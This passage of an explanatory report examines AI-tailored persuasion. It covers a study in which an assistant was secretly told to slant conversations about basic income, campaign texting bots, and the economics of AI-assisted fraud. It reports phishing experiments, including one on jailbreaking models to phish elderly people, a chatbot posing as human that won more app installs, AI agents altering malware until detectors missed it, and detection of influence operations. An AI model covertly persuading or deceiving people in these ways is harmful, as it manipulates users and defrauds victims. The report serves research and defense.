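| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, which could be chance | 21 percentage points |

The subject seldom came up, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

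The rarity of these conversations explains only part of the gap. Among people whose assistant argued its assigned side at least once, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views shifted no more. The covert remarks were also short. Sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

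A pilot in the four weeks before the main experiment suggests that a hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media and secretly told it to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The main obstacle to covert persuasion therefore seems to be getting people to pay attention to the subject for more than a sentence or two.

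Covert persuasion also had a downside for the platform. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Before the study, the researchers used software to refine the secret instructions so that the remarks would be frequent and natural, not more persuasive. They then left the instructions unchanged for eight weeks, regardless of how users reacted. Participants answered a question about basic income every week. A company trying to persuade them could have used those answers to find better arguments for each kind of user.

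The company would need many users to do so. Suppose two sets of instructions differ in effect by 0.017 standard deviations, half of the effect measured here. Judging by the precision of this experiment, the company would need about 11,000 people for each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The large chatbot companies have far more users than that, but few other senders do. Learning which argument works on one user would be harder still, because each user has so few conversations about the subject.

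### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns that use AI to text voters also get little of their attention, but they can choose the subject. Bots from Convos, one of several companies that sell them, open with a one-sentence introduction and a question. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive promising that the bot answers within 30 seconds in any language. The bots draw on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), and voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

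Some campaigns disclose in the first message that the voter is texting with an AI. One founder said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people ask more questions when they know. His evidence is anecdotal, but an experiment also suggests that disclosure does a campaign little harm. In the first survey by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

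Javaid reports that the campaign also uses what the bots record about voters' concerns to shape its later messages. If many voters ask about police reform, for example, the campaign can put police reform in its next text. This adapts the messages to what people bring up but doesn't test what changes their minds. The voters who reply are not typical, and a long conversation may show only that someone enjoys arguing. To learn which answers persuade, a campaign would have to assign different answers at random and later ask all the voters, including those who stopped replying, about their choice.

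Few people reply. In Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 responded, or about 1%. Vector Political, the vendor that put the response rate at 5 to 10%, also told Javaid that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1%. Vector's two rates could both be true if voters receive several texts each, or if the higher one includes people who reply only to say "stop".

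Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading a voter, including the cost of getting their attention. They used Meta ads to invite people to talk to a chatbot, with and without a $1 payment. They also estimated the cost of chatbot conversations with paid survey participants and, for comparison, of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
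|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on finding people to talk to. The chatbots' advantage also depends on how much of their effect the researchers assumed would survive in a real campaign. In the researchers' survey, a human video and a chatbot each had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks, but they assumed that all of this effect would survive for the chatbot and only 1% for the YouTube ad. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate among 12 experts they asked.

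The experts' median estimate for the ad was 14%, which would bring its cost down to about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The lowest estimate is defensible because field experiments on campaigning have found so little persuasion, but a chatbot's effect would probably shrink outside a survey too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that ads are still much easier to use on a large scale.

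The Wisconsin figures allow a rough estimate of what texting could achieve. If each of the 10,000 people who responded had a conversation as effective as those in the survey, the bot would have won about 500 votes. At an assumed 3 cents per text, each vote would have cost $66, similar to the estimates for Meta ads. The true number of votes is probably lower, since some replies may have been complaints or requests to stop. By comparison, if ordinary texts worked as well as they did in 2018, sending them to 1.1 million known supporters would bring about 2,750 more people to the polls without any conversation.

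## Personalized fraud at scale

A fraudster who spends $66 to find a victim may take thousands of dollars and can use some of it to find the next one, whereas a campaign that spends $66 to win a vote gets no money back. According to FBI figures cited by AARP, an organization for older people, Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, including $7.7 billion lost by people aged 60 and over. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the total, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), which uses the same figures.

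### Why testing suits fraud

A fraudster gets clearer feedback than a political campaign or a shop. A campaign can't see how each person voted, and a shop can't tell from a sale whether the customer would have bought anyway. But people don't send money to a fake investment fund unless someone has deceived them, so a fraudster can credit every payment to the messages that led to it. The fraudster therefore doesn't need a control group to learn whether the messages work, though finding out which of two variants works better still requires random assignment.

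A fraudster also doesn't need to be truthful or consistent. A political party that promises drivers a tax cut and environmentalists a tax rise risks being exposed by a journalist who compares the two leaflets. A fraudster can pose as a lonely widow to one person and a police officer to another, then abandon both identities the next day. Fraudsters also don't have to check a model's messages for invented claims, as an honest sender does, and can keep any that bring in money.

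Fraud can pay even when almost everyone ignores it. Suppose a fraudster keeps $600 from each victim after paying the people who launder the money. A worker who researches each target and writes a personal message costs $3 per message, and AI does the same job for 5 cents. The fraudster breaks even when

success rate = cost per message / money kept per victim

This is 1 in 200 for the worker and 1 in 12,000 for the AI. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, 100,000 messages bring these results:

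| | Worker tailors each message | AI tailors each message |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| Money from 100 victims | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result | $240,000 loss | $55,000 profit |

All these figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out the cheaper option of writing one generic message and sending it to all 100,000 people for almost nothing. AI improves on that only if tailored messages succeed more often, if varied wording gets past filters that would block a repeated text, or if the fraud requires a conversation with each target. Whether tailored messages work better than a good generic one matters as much in fraud as in politics.

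Testing costs a fraudster less than it costs a campaign, which has to pay people to watch its ads and answer questions. The people who receive a fraudster's test messages are also potential victims, so the test brings in money while it runs. But few recipients pay, so small improvements are hard to detect. If one recipient in 1,000 pays, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 23,500 people per variant, and detecting a 10% improvement takes about 1.6 million. Clicks and replies are more frequent, so fraudsters, like other senders, have a reason to optimize for them.

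### Experiments with phishing emails

*Phishing* messages pose as a trustworthy sender to get people to open a link, reveal a password or send money. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to one target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do this without human help. The researchers recruited 101 people at and around universities, who stated their affiliation and field and expected marketing emails. Each person was randomly assigned to receive one of four kinds of email.

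| Email | What it was based on | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, edited to pass filters | The audience's university ties | 12% |
| One email by human experts for the whole group | The audience's interest in research work | 54% |
| A separate AI email for each person | An automated web search on that person | 54% |
| The same, with human corrections | The same | 56% |

The AI emails got as many clicks as the human experts' emails and four and a half times as many as the spam. The web search found accurate and useful information about 88% of the targets and described the wrong person in 4% of cases. Each AI email cost about 4 cents, while researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes.

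The best evidence on tailoring is the comparison with the experts. They wrote a single email for about 25 people, offering research work to students of any subject, and it did as well as emails that mentioned each person's own projects. In comments afterwards, about 40% of people in the AI groups said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. Yet people in the AI groups were no more likely to click. Similarly, readers of tailored political arguments found them well fitted but did not change their minds more. With groups this small, however, the true difference in click rates could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The study also had no group that received a generic email written by the same AI, which would have isolated the effect of tailoring.

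Heiding and colleagues went on to estimate the profit from each email. In simplified form:

profit per email = p × q × m − costs

In this formula, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a loss, and m is the average loss, for which the researchers used an industry estimate of $136. They had no credible figure for q, so they used the rate at which visitors to legitimate companies' websites become customers, which has a median of 2.35%. An AI email then brings in an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72. Subtracting 5 cents for computing and sending, and 9 cents for a minute of work at Russian wages, leaves $1.58. At that rate, a fraudster needs about 10,200 targets to recover the $16,120 that the researchers estimate it costs to build the software. With the highest conversion rate they considered, the fraudster needs about 2,900 targets, and with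 the lowest, about 54,000.

The model probably overstates the advantage of AI. It counts 30 minutes of work per recipient for the human experts' email, although they wrote one email for the whole group. If those 30 minutes are spread over 25 recipients, the human email is about as profitable as the AI one. Heiding and colleagues expect a single shared email to do worse with larger and more varied audiences, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The estimated profit also depends on a click rate above 50%. At 4.5%, the AI email would earn 14 cents, about what it costs.

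That 4.5% is the click rate per email in a later experiment with older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists and recruited 108 volunteers from two organizations for older people in California, who agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each volunteer got one to three AI-written phishing emails, 268 in all, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

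Since AI wrote all the emails, the experiment cannot show whether they worked better than ordinary phishing. The emails also came from templates, so the experiment did not test tailoring to individuals. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers may have been more cautious than usual, because they knew about the study and got several emails within a few days. Neither experiment measured how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to give away a password or money.

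Heiding and Lermen warn that fraudsters could test many emails on small groups and then send the best ones widely. This is statistically feasible for clicks, because distinguishing a click rate of 9% from one of 4% takes only about 380 people per variant. But the email with the most clicks may not bring in the most money. For example, the beauty ads with the highest click rate had the lowest purchase rate.

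### Romance scams

Frauds that run for weeks give the sender far more chances to learn about one person. In *romance-baiting*, a stranger strikes up a friendship or romance by text message and later steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five victims and 145 insiders from the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run many of these scams. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked.

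The compounds were already personalizing by hand. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team used the answers to decide whether to continue, and dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. This selected people rather than messages, and saved weeks of labour on targets who would never pay. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, and senior staff took over to extract the money.

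From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to translate, polish their writing and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. A minority described newer practices, such as managers handing out collections of prompts that had worked well. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models.

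Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could take over the trust-building. For a week, 22 people spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners, believing both were human. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was software built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

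The result is striking but fragile. A standard test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many participants installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners lacked the experience of real scammers. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

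The experiment also does not show how much the AI gained from learning about each person. Participants praised it as a good listener who was interested in everything they said, and such attention may win most people's trust without much adaptation. To separate the effect of attention from that of adaptation, researchers would need a third partner that was equally attentive but could not remember earlier conversations.

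### What fraudsters have done with AI

The FBI's report for 2025 was its first with a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard. That is about 4% of all reported losses, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* adds that AI had a confirmed role in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. The FBI warns that the true figures may be higher, and victims often can't know whether AI wrote the messages they received. The totals don't separate faked videos from translated text messages, so they don't measure personalized testing.

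OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages, and forge documents. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. Based on their conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI estimates that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. The company concludes that such groups use whatever stories they think will work best, but its report describes no systematic comparison of these stories.

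Another Cambodian network went further in automating its conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia used both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT's help. Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* adds that each target chose from a list of fictitious women and types of relationship, and that OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Asking targets for their preferences is an easy way to personalize messages, because the fraudster doesn't have to infer them.

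Fraudsters can also buy such help from one another. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot among its cases of AI-enhanced fraud. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users on Telegram and advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence. In one example, a user uploaded a photo of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. The reply was tailored to one person, but this isn't evidence that anyone tested it against other compliments.

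The closest documented example of an automatic loop comes from espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with apparent links to the Russian state that used AI to send phishing emails and watch for accounts it had broken into. Anthropic describes a human operator refining the instructions for the emails. Other AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and kept modifying it until the products no longer detected it, without a person choosing the next version. Software can be tested this way repeatedly, but a person who has seen through a trick is likely to stay suspicious.

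These cases are strong evidence that fraudsters use AI to translate, draft and converse, but weak evidence that they test variants. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found a scam network using AI to make its existing work more efficient instead of building new methods around it. The lack of evidence for testing should not be very reassuring, because an AI company can see a request for ten versions of a message but usually not who answered or paid. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are the most notable and novel, not the typical ones.

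### Scam ads on Meta

Fraudsters who advertise on a platform can let it test their ads for them. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which is more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ software suggested ten variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities, and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run them all and direct his money to those that performed best. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces his account.

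Horwitz declined, partly because some of the suggested claims were false, so nobody knows how much the testing would have added. His own ads reached more than 20,000 people and brought over three dozen inquiries. If he spent the $300 he had planned, each inquiry cost about $8. A real fraudster who kept $600 from each victim would recover the cost of the ads if one inquirer in 72 paid.

Some real scams run in many versions. Which? (2025) cites research by the firm Fenimore Harper on an investment scam that used faked videos of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. The advertisers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 Meta ads in one month, or about £84 each. They may have been testing variants or replacing ads that Meta had removed.

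The platform's software can also find the victims. Suppose that 2% of users are drawn to promises of quick returns and click on such an ad 5% of the time, while everyone else clicks 0.2% of the time. If the software showed the ad to people at random, about 0.3% of views would lead to a click. But Meta's ad auctions favor people who the software predicts will respond. Once it has some early clicks to learn from, it might give the receptive 2% of users 40% of the views. The click rate would then be about 2.1%, or seven times as high.

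The fraudster in this example supplies an ad and a budget but no personal data, and never learns what makes these people receptive, which may be debt, loneliness or unemployment. One man who answered Horwitz's ad had seen it while "up all night looking for work". No one at the platform has to decide to target such people either, because software that shows ads to the people most likely to click will find them.

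A click can also expose a person to other fraudsters. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters described in November 2025, the company's software tends to show more scam ads to people who have clicked on one, because it picks ads to match each person's interests. The platform can therefore learn about an individual, which is very hard for ordinary senders to do, and use what it learns to benefit any advertiser with a similar ad. Reuters does not say how many more scam ads these users see.

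The same documents suggest how large the business was:

- In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.
- It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.
- Its safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

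Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. In the replies Reuters quotes, he does not dispute that people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them.

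Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to the documents. It charged other suspected fraudsters more to win an auction. Stone said that in tests of this policy, scam reports fell and ad revenue declined slightly. A surcharge should drive out the least profitable scams first, so the remaining scams may be those that take the most from each victim.

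Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests enforcement can work. In 2024 the company calculated that 19% of its revenue from China came from ads for scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure.

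The reports led two US senators to call for investigations, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, alleging that Meta had helped to create scam ads as well as profiting from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). A class action filed that November alleges that Meta directed people who had lost money in cryptocurrency scams to further scams that offered to recover it (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). If true, this would be an especially harmful case of personalization.

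On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that investigators found millions of deceptive ads, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. The Commission said Meta had not properly assessed the danger or done enough to detect the fake accounts behind the ads. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual global revenue, or more than $12 billion at 2025 levels. In the internal documents, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, much less than the $7 billion a year it was earning from its most suspicious ads.

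## Detecting adaptive message campaigns

An adaptive campaign is harder to recognize than a scam ad that promises returns of 10% a week, because each recipient sees only one message, which may look ordinary. Suppose a lender sends 40 variants of a loan offer, and its software learns that people who have just missed a rent payment respond best to a line about eviction. Every text is polite and accurate. If the campaign is wrong, it is because of the rule that decides who gets the line about eviction, and recipients can't see that rule. To detect it, an observer has to compare many messages and know who received them and how the mix changed over time.

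### Why judging one text is not enough

One shortcut for detecting these campaigns is to check whether AI wrote the messages. Early detectors were bad at this. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, recognized only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company withdrew it within six months. Detectors have since improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested had error rates near zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer.

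Operators try to hide signs that AI wrote their text. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some had asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left the sentences garbled.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a campaign is deceptive, because honest senders use AI and dishonest ones use human writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that ChatGPT users in Russia were promoting. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A detector would probably have correctly classified most of these as human-written, while flagging the newsletter of any charity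 that drafts with ChatGPT.

### What each observer can see

| Observer | Information available | What it can reveal | Likely false alarms | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Messages, viewers, responses, links, devices, payment accounts | Accounts acting together; traffic shifting to winning variants | Advertising agencies, franchises, any company that tests its ads | Private chats on other services |
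| AI company | Prompts, answers, uploaded files | Bulk writing; test results pasted into prompts | Copywriters and marketing agencies | Who saw the messages; models that run on the sender's own computers |
| Reader of an ad library | Published ads, advertisers' names, dates | Contradictory promises, near-identical ads under different names | Local branches with different offers | Responses to each variant; emails and texts |
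| Collector of donated data | What volunteers saw, and facts about the volunteers | Which kinds of people got which message | Chance differences in small samples | Rare variants; people who would never volunteer |
| Owner of test accounts | What the platform shows to invented people | How delivery changes with the profile | Random variation in ad auctions | Targeting that uses real purchases or contact lists |

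Platforms can see more of a campaign than anyone else. To find variants of one message, their software can turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. "Pay £2 to release your parcel" would be close to "A small customs fee is due on this delivery", although the two have no words in common. Comparing meanings would miss a party that promises drivers a tax cut and environmentalists a tax rise, so the software also has to link accounts that share a device, a web address or a bank account. For example, 300 ads from 40 accounts may look unrelated until the software finds that all 40 accounts send buyers' money to the same two places.

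The platform can then track each variant's share of the views. If ten variants start with 10% each and one ends up with 70%, a person or program is probably favoring the variants that perform best. A simple measure is the sum of the squared shares, which in this case rises from 0.10 to about 0.50. But if the sender matches messages to groups, the overall shares may not change. If variant A does better among the young and B among the old, and the groups are equally large, each variant can have half of all views on both the first day and the last. The platform has to measure shares within groups, without knowing which groups the sender's software distinguishes.

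On Meta, a shift of traffic towards winning ads is even weaker evidence of an adaptive campaign, because Meta's own software makes that shift for any advertiser who allows it. A platform may also enforce its rules less strictly against its best customers. Fortune (2025) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's business in China, which found that more than 75% of harmful ad spending came from accounts with Meta's partner protections.

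An AI company can't see how the messages its model writes are delivered. It gets about the clearest evidence of adaptive selection it could when a user pastes in a table of click rates and asks for more messages like the top three. Most requests are more ambiguous. OpenAI noted that some prompts in a suspected Chinese attempt to recruit American officials and analysts looked like ordinary drafting of job invitations. For such reasons, OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges.

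A sender can also run a campaign without using an AI company's service. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who is now prime minister, but the model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to OpenAI, the wider programme ran Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

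Outsiders see much less. Some laws now require platforms to provide an *ad library*, a public database of the ads they run. It typically shows the ad, the advertiser's stated name and the dates, and for political ads it may add rough figures for spending, views, and the age and gender of the audience. Someone who compares a party's ads can catch contradictory promises, but can't see what an advertiser has learned, because the library leaves out the clicks and sales for each variant. An ad that stops running after two days may have lost a test, used up its budget or broken a rule.

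Donated data come from volunteers who install software that records the ads they see, as in the study of voter suppression ads in 2016. This method can link a message to the kind of person who got it, but it fails when a campaign uses large numbers of variants. Suppose a campaign shows 50 variants to 10,000 people each on a platform with 100 million users. A panel of 2,000 volunteers will include about ten of the recipients, who together will have seen about nine different variants, nearly all of them once. The researchers would learn that the campaign exists, but not which variant works best or with whom.

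Test accounts let a researcher choose the profiles, such as a retired nurse and a student who follow the same pages. The researcher needs many accounts of each kind because ad auctions vary from hour to hour. The platform may delete these accounts because they are fake.

### A million advertisers and a thousand abusers

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's one million advertisers run abusive campaigns. The platform's detector catches 90% of those advertisers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

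| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8% of the flagged advertisers are abusive. The share is low because there are so many honest advertisers, and catching all 1,000 abusers would raise it to just 9%. For 95% of its bans to be correct while still catching 900 abusers, the platform could wrongly ban no more than about 47 honest advertisers, or one in every 21,000.

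A second check helps if it makes mistakes for different reasons than the first. Suppose it also catches 90% of abusive advertisers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Applying it to the 10,890 flagged advertisers leaves 810 abusive ones and about 100 honest ones, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. But if both checks look for large numbers of variants and shifting traffic, an honest company that sets off one will often set off the other. If a fifth of the honest advertisers flagged by the first check are also flagged by the second, about 2,000 remain alongside the 810 abusive ones, and most of the flags are wrong again.

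The same arithmetic appears in real enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistaken removals at less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content and about one in ten of the pieces removed. The first figure makes the same errors look much rarer. Missed cases are harder to count. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company took down 92% of the scam ads it removed in 2025 before anyone had reported them, but that percentage leaves out the scam ads Meta never removed.

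### Influence operations that companies caught

In a *covert influence operation*, a government, a hired firm or some other group spreads political messages through accounts that hide who runs them. These groups have a motive to test and tailor their messages, and OpenAI and Meta have published many cases of these operations since 2025.

Investigators often started with one small part of a campaign and traced its connections to the rest. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who was writing articles about African politics. Many appeared on real African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible sign that the man existed, and his photograph matched a law student's profile in St Petersburg. In the Burke Institute case, AI-written social media posts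 led investigators to the website, where most of the content was not made with ChatGPT. The operators' use of AI helped expose a scheme that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

Meta has caught some networks before they found an audience. Its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes removing 157 Facebook accounts, 19 pages and 17 Instagram accounts that originated in China and targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. The *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers an Iranian operation at an early stage and a Pakistani network that used AI widely. By September, the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had chapters on AI-enabled operations and on how the long-running Doppelganger campaign was moving "beyond brute force".

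Most of the operations OpenAI describes reached few people. The largest Facebook page in the African case had about 3,000 followers, and typical posts in a campaign to defend an alleged cult leader in Argentina drew fewer than ten reactions. Both operations reached more people when real news sites published their articles. The Burke Institute's network had Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, though its ordinary posts got few views. These operators gained readers mainly through existing news sites or by building their own followings, and there is no sign that they gained them by matching messages to individuals.

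The clearest mention of testing is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The people it describes probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT to help with their work reports, one of which proposed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid ads and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". OpenAI gives no results from any such test, and most of the posts it found drew little or no response.

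Operations this small could hardly have learned from their audiences anyway. A sender needs about 2,300 views of each variant to distinguish a 1% response rate from a 2% one. On one YouTube channel in the campaign against Takaichi, no video had more than four views. That campaign did replace its main hashtag with a more idiomatic Japanese one in November 2025, but the change looks like a correction by someone with better Japanese rather than a response to readers.

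View counts can mislead an operator about which message is better written. One prompt produced seven tweets for Rybar, a Russian network, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57, but the first was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and the second by one with 827. Views per follower also differed, at about 0.25 and 0.07, but an operator can't credit that difference to the wording either, because the accounts had different audiences.

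The known cases are not a representative sample, because a campaign that tests carefully, uses its own AI model and keeps its accounts separate is less likely to be caught. The evidence is also split between companies, since OpenAI sees the prompts and Meta sees how users respond. Tech Policy Press' *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing With AI* criticizes company reports for concentrating on naming and blocking the actors and neglecting how their accounts work together, which is the evidence needed to detect adaptive campaigns.

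### The GoLaxy documents

The boldest claims about tailored propaganda concern GoLaxy, a Beijing data company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson published 399 pages of the company's leaked internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Their essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes content customized to a person's values, beliefs and vulnerabilities. In The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Benson says he was most struck by how adaptable the fake personas were. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or tools for psychologically profiling individuals.

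The papers make more modest claims about working software. In a pitch to leaders of the Academy, apparently from 2020, GoLaxy staff claimed to run hundreds of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. They had software that could reword one draft into several versions with the same meaning. They also claimed an early ability to profile the psychology of groups, but called all this only the first step of a long march. A separate project set out to profile 200,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong by gender, age, occupation, location and education. In experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring GPT-4's arguments to much the same traits did not make them more persuasive.

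Another paper proposes a "closed loop" that would assess the situation, find targets, deliver content and evaluate the effect. Personalized testing follows this loop, but the paper presents it as a goal. The scheduling rules that GoLaxy wrote down in November 2020 are much cruder and don't depend on how readers respond. Several bots could post the same message at once, but each bot had to wait four hours before repeating it. The rules also spaced likes and follows hours apart, partly because internet addresses were in short supply.

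Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) reports that the accounts identified from the GoLaxy files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be largely in testing. It also reports that the company was short of money and struggled to create fake people on Facebook. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarizes the work of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. For one project, GoLaxy planned at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English. Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four accounts to the company, and part of the evidence was that GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them.

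Neither account describes GoLaxy comparing two messages and keeping the better one. The company advertised adaptive selection to people whose support it wanted, but no one has shown that it used the method. However, the files are a few years old, and better language models have since removed one of the company's obstacles, a shortage of staff who write well in foreign languages.

The files are better evidence on detection. GoLaxy tried to avoid it by giving each persona its own device, a stable internet address and posting hours that suited its supposed time zone. Ohlberg notes that this makes coordination harder to spot but also more laborious to expand. A platform that looks for shared devices can therefore limit an operation it fails to detect, because each additional persona takes more work.

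### Why honest marketers leave the same traces

Software that looks for clusters of related ads, machine writing and shifting traffic finds evidence of message testing, which is legal and usually harmless. For example, a hospital charity might hire an agency to run 50 AI-written appeals. The agency would pay from one account, link every ad to one donation page and move the budget to whichever appeals raise the most. The software would flag this charity as readily as a fake one that had copied its methods.

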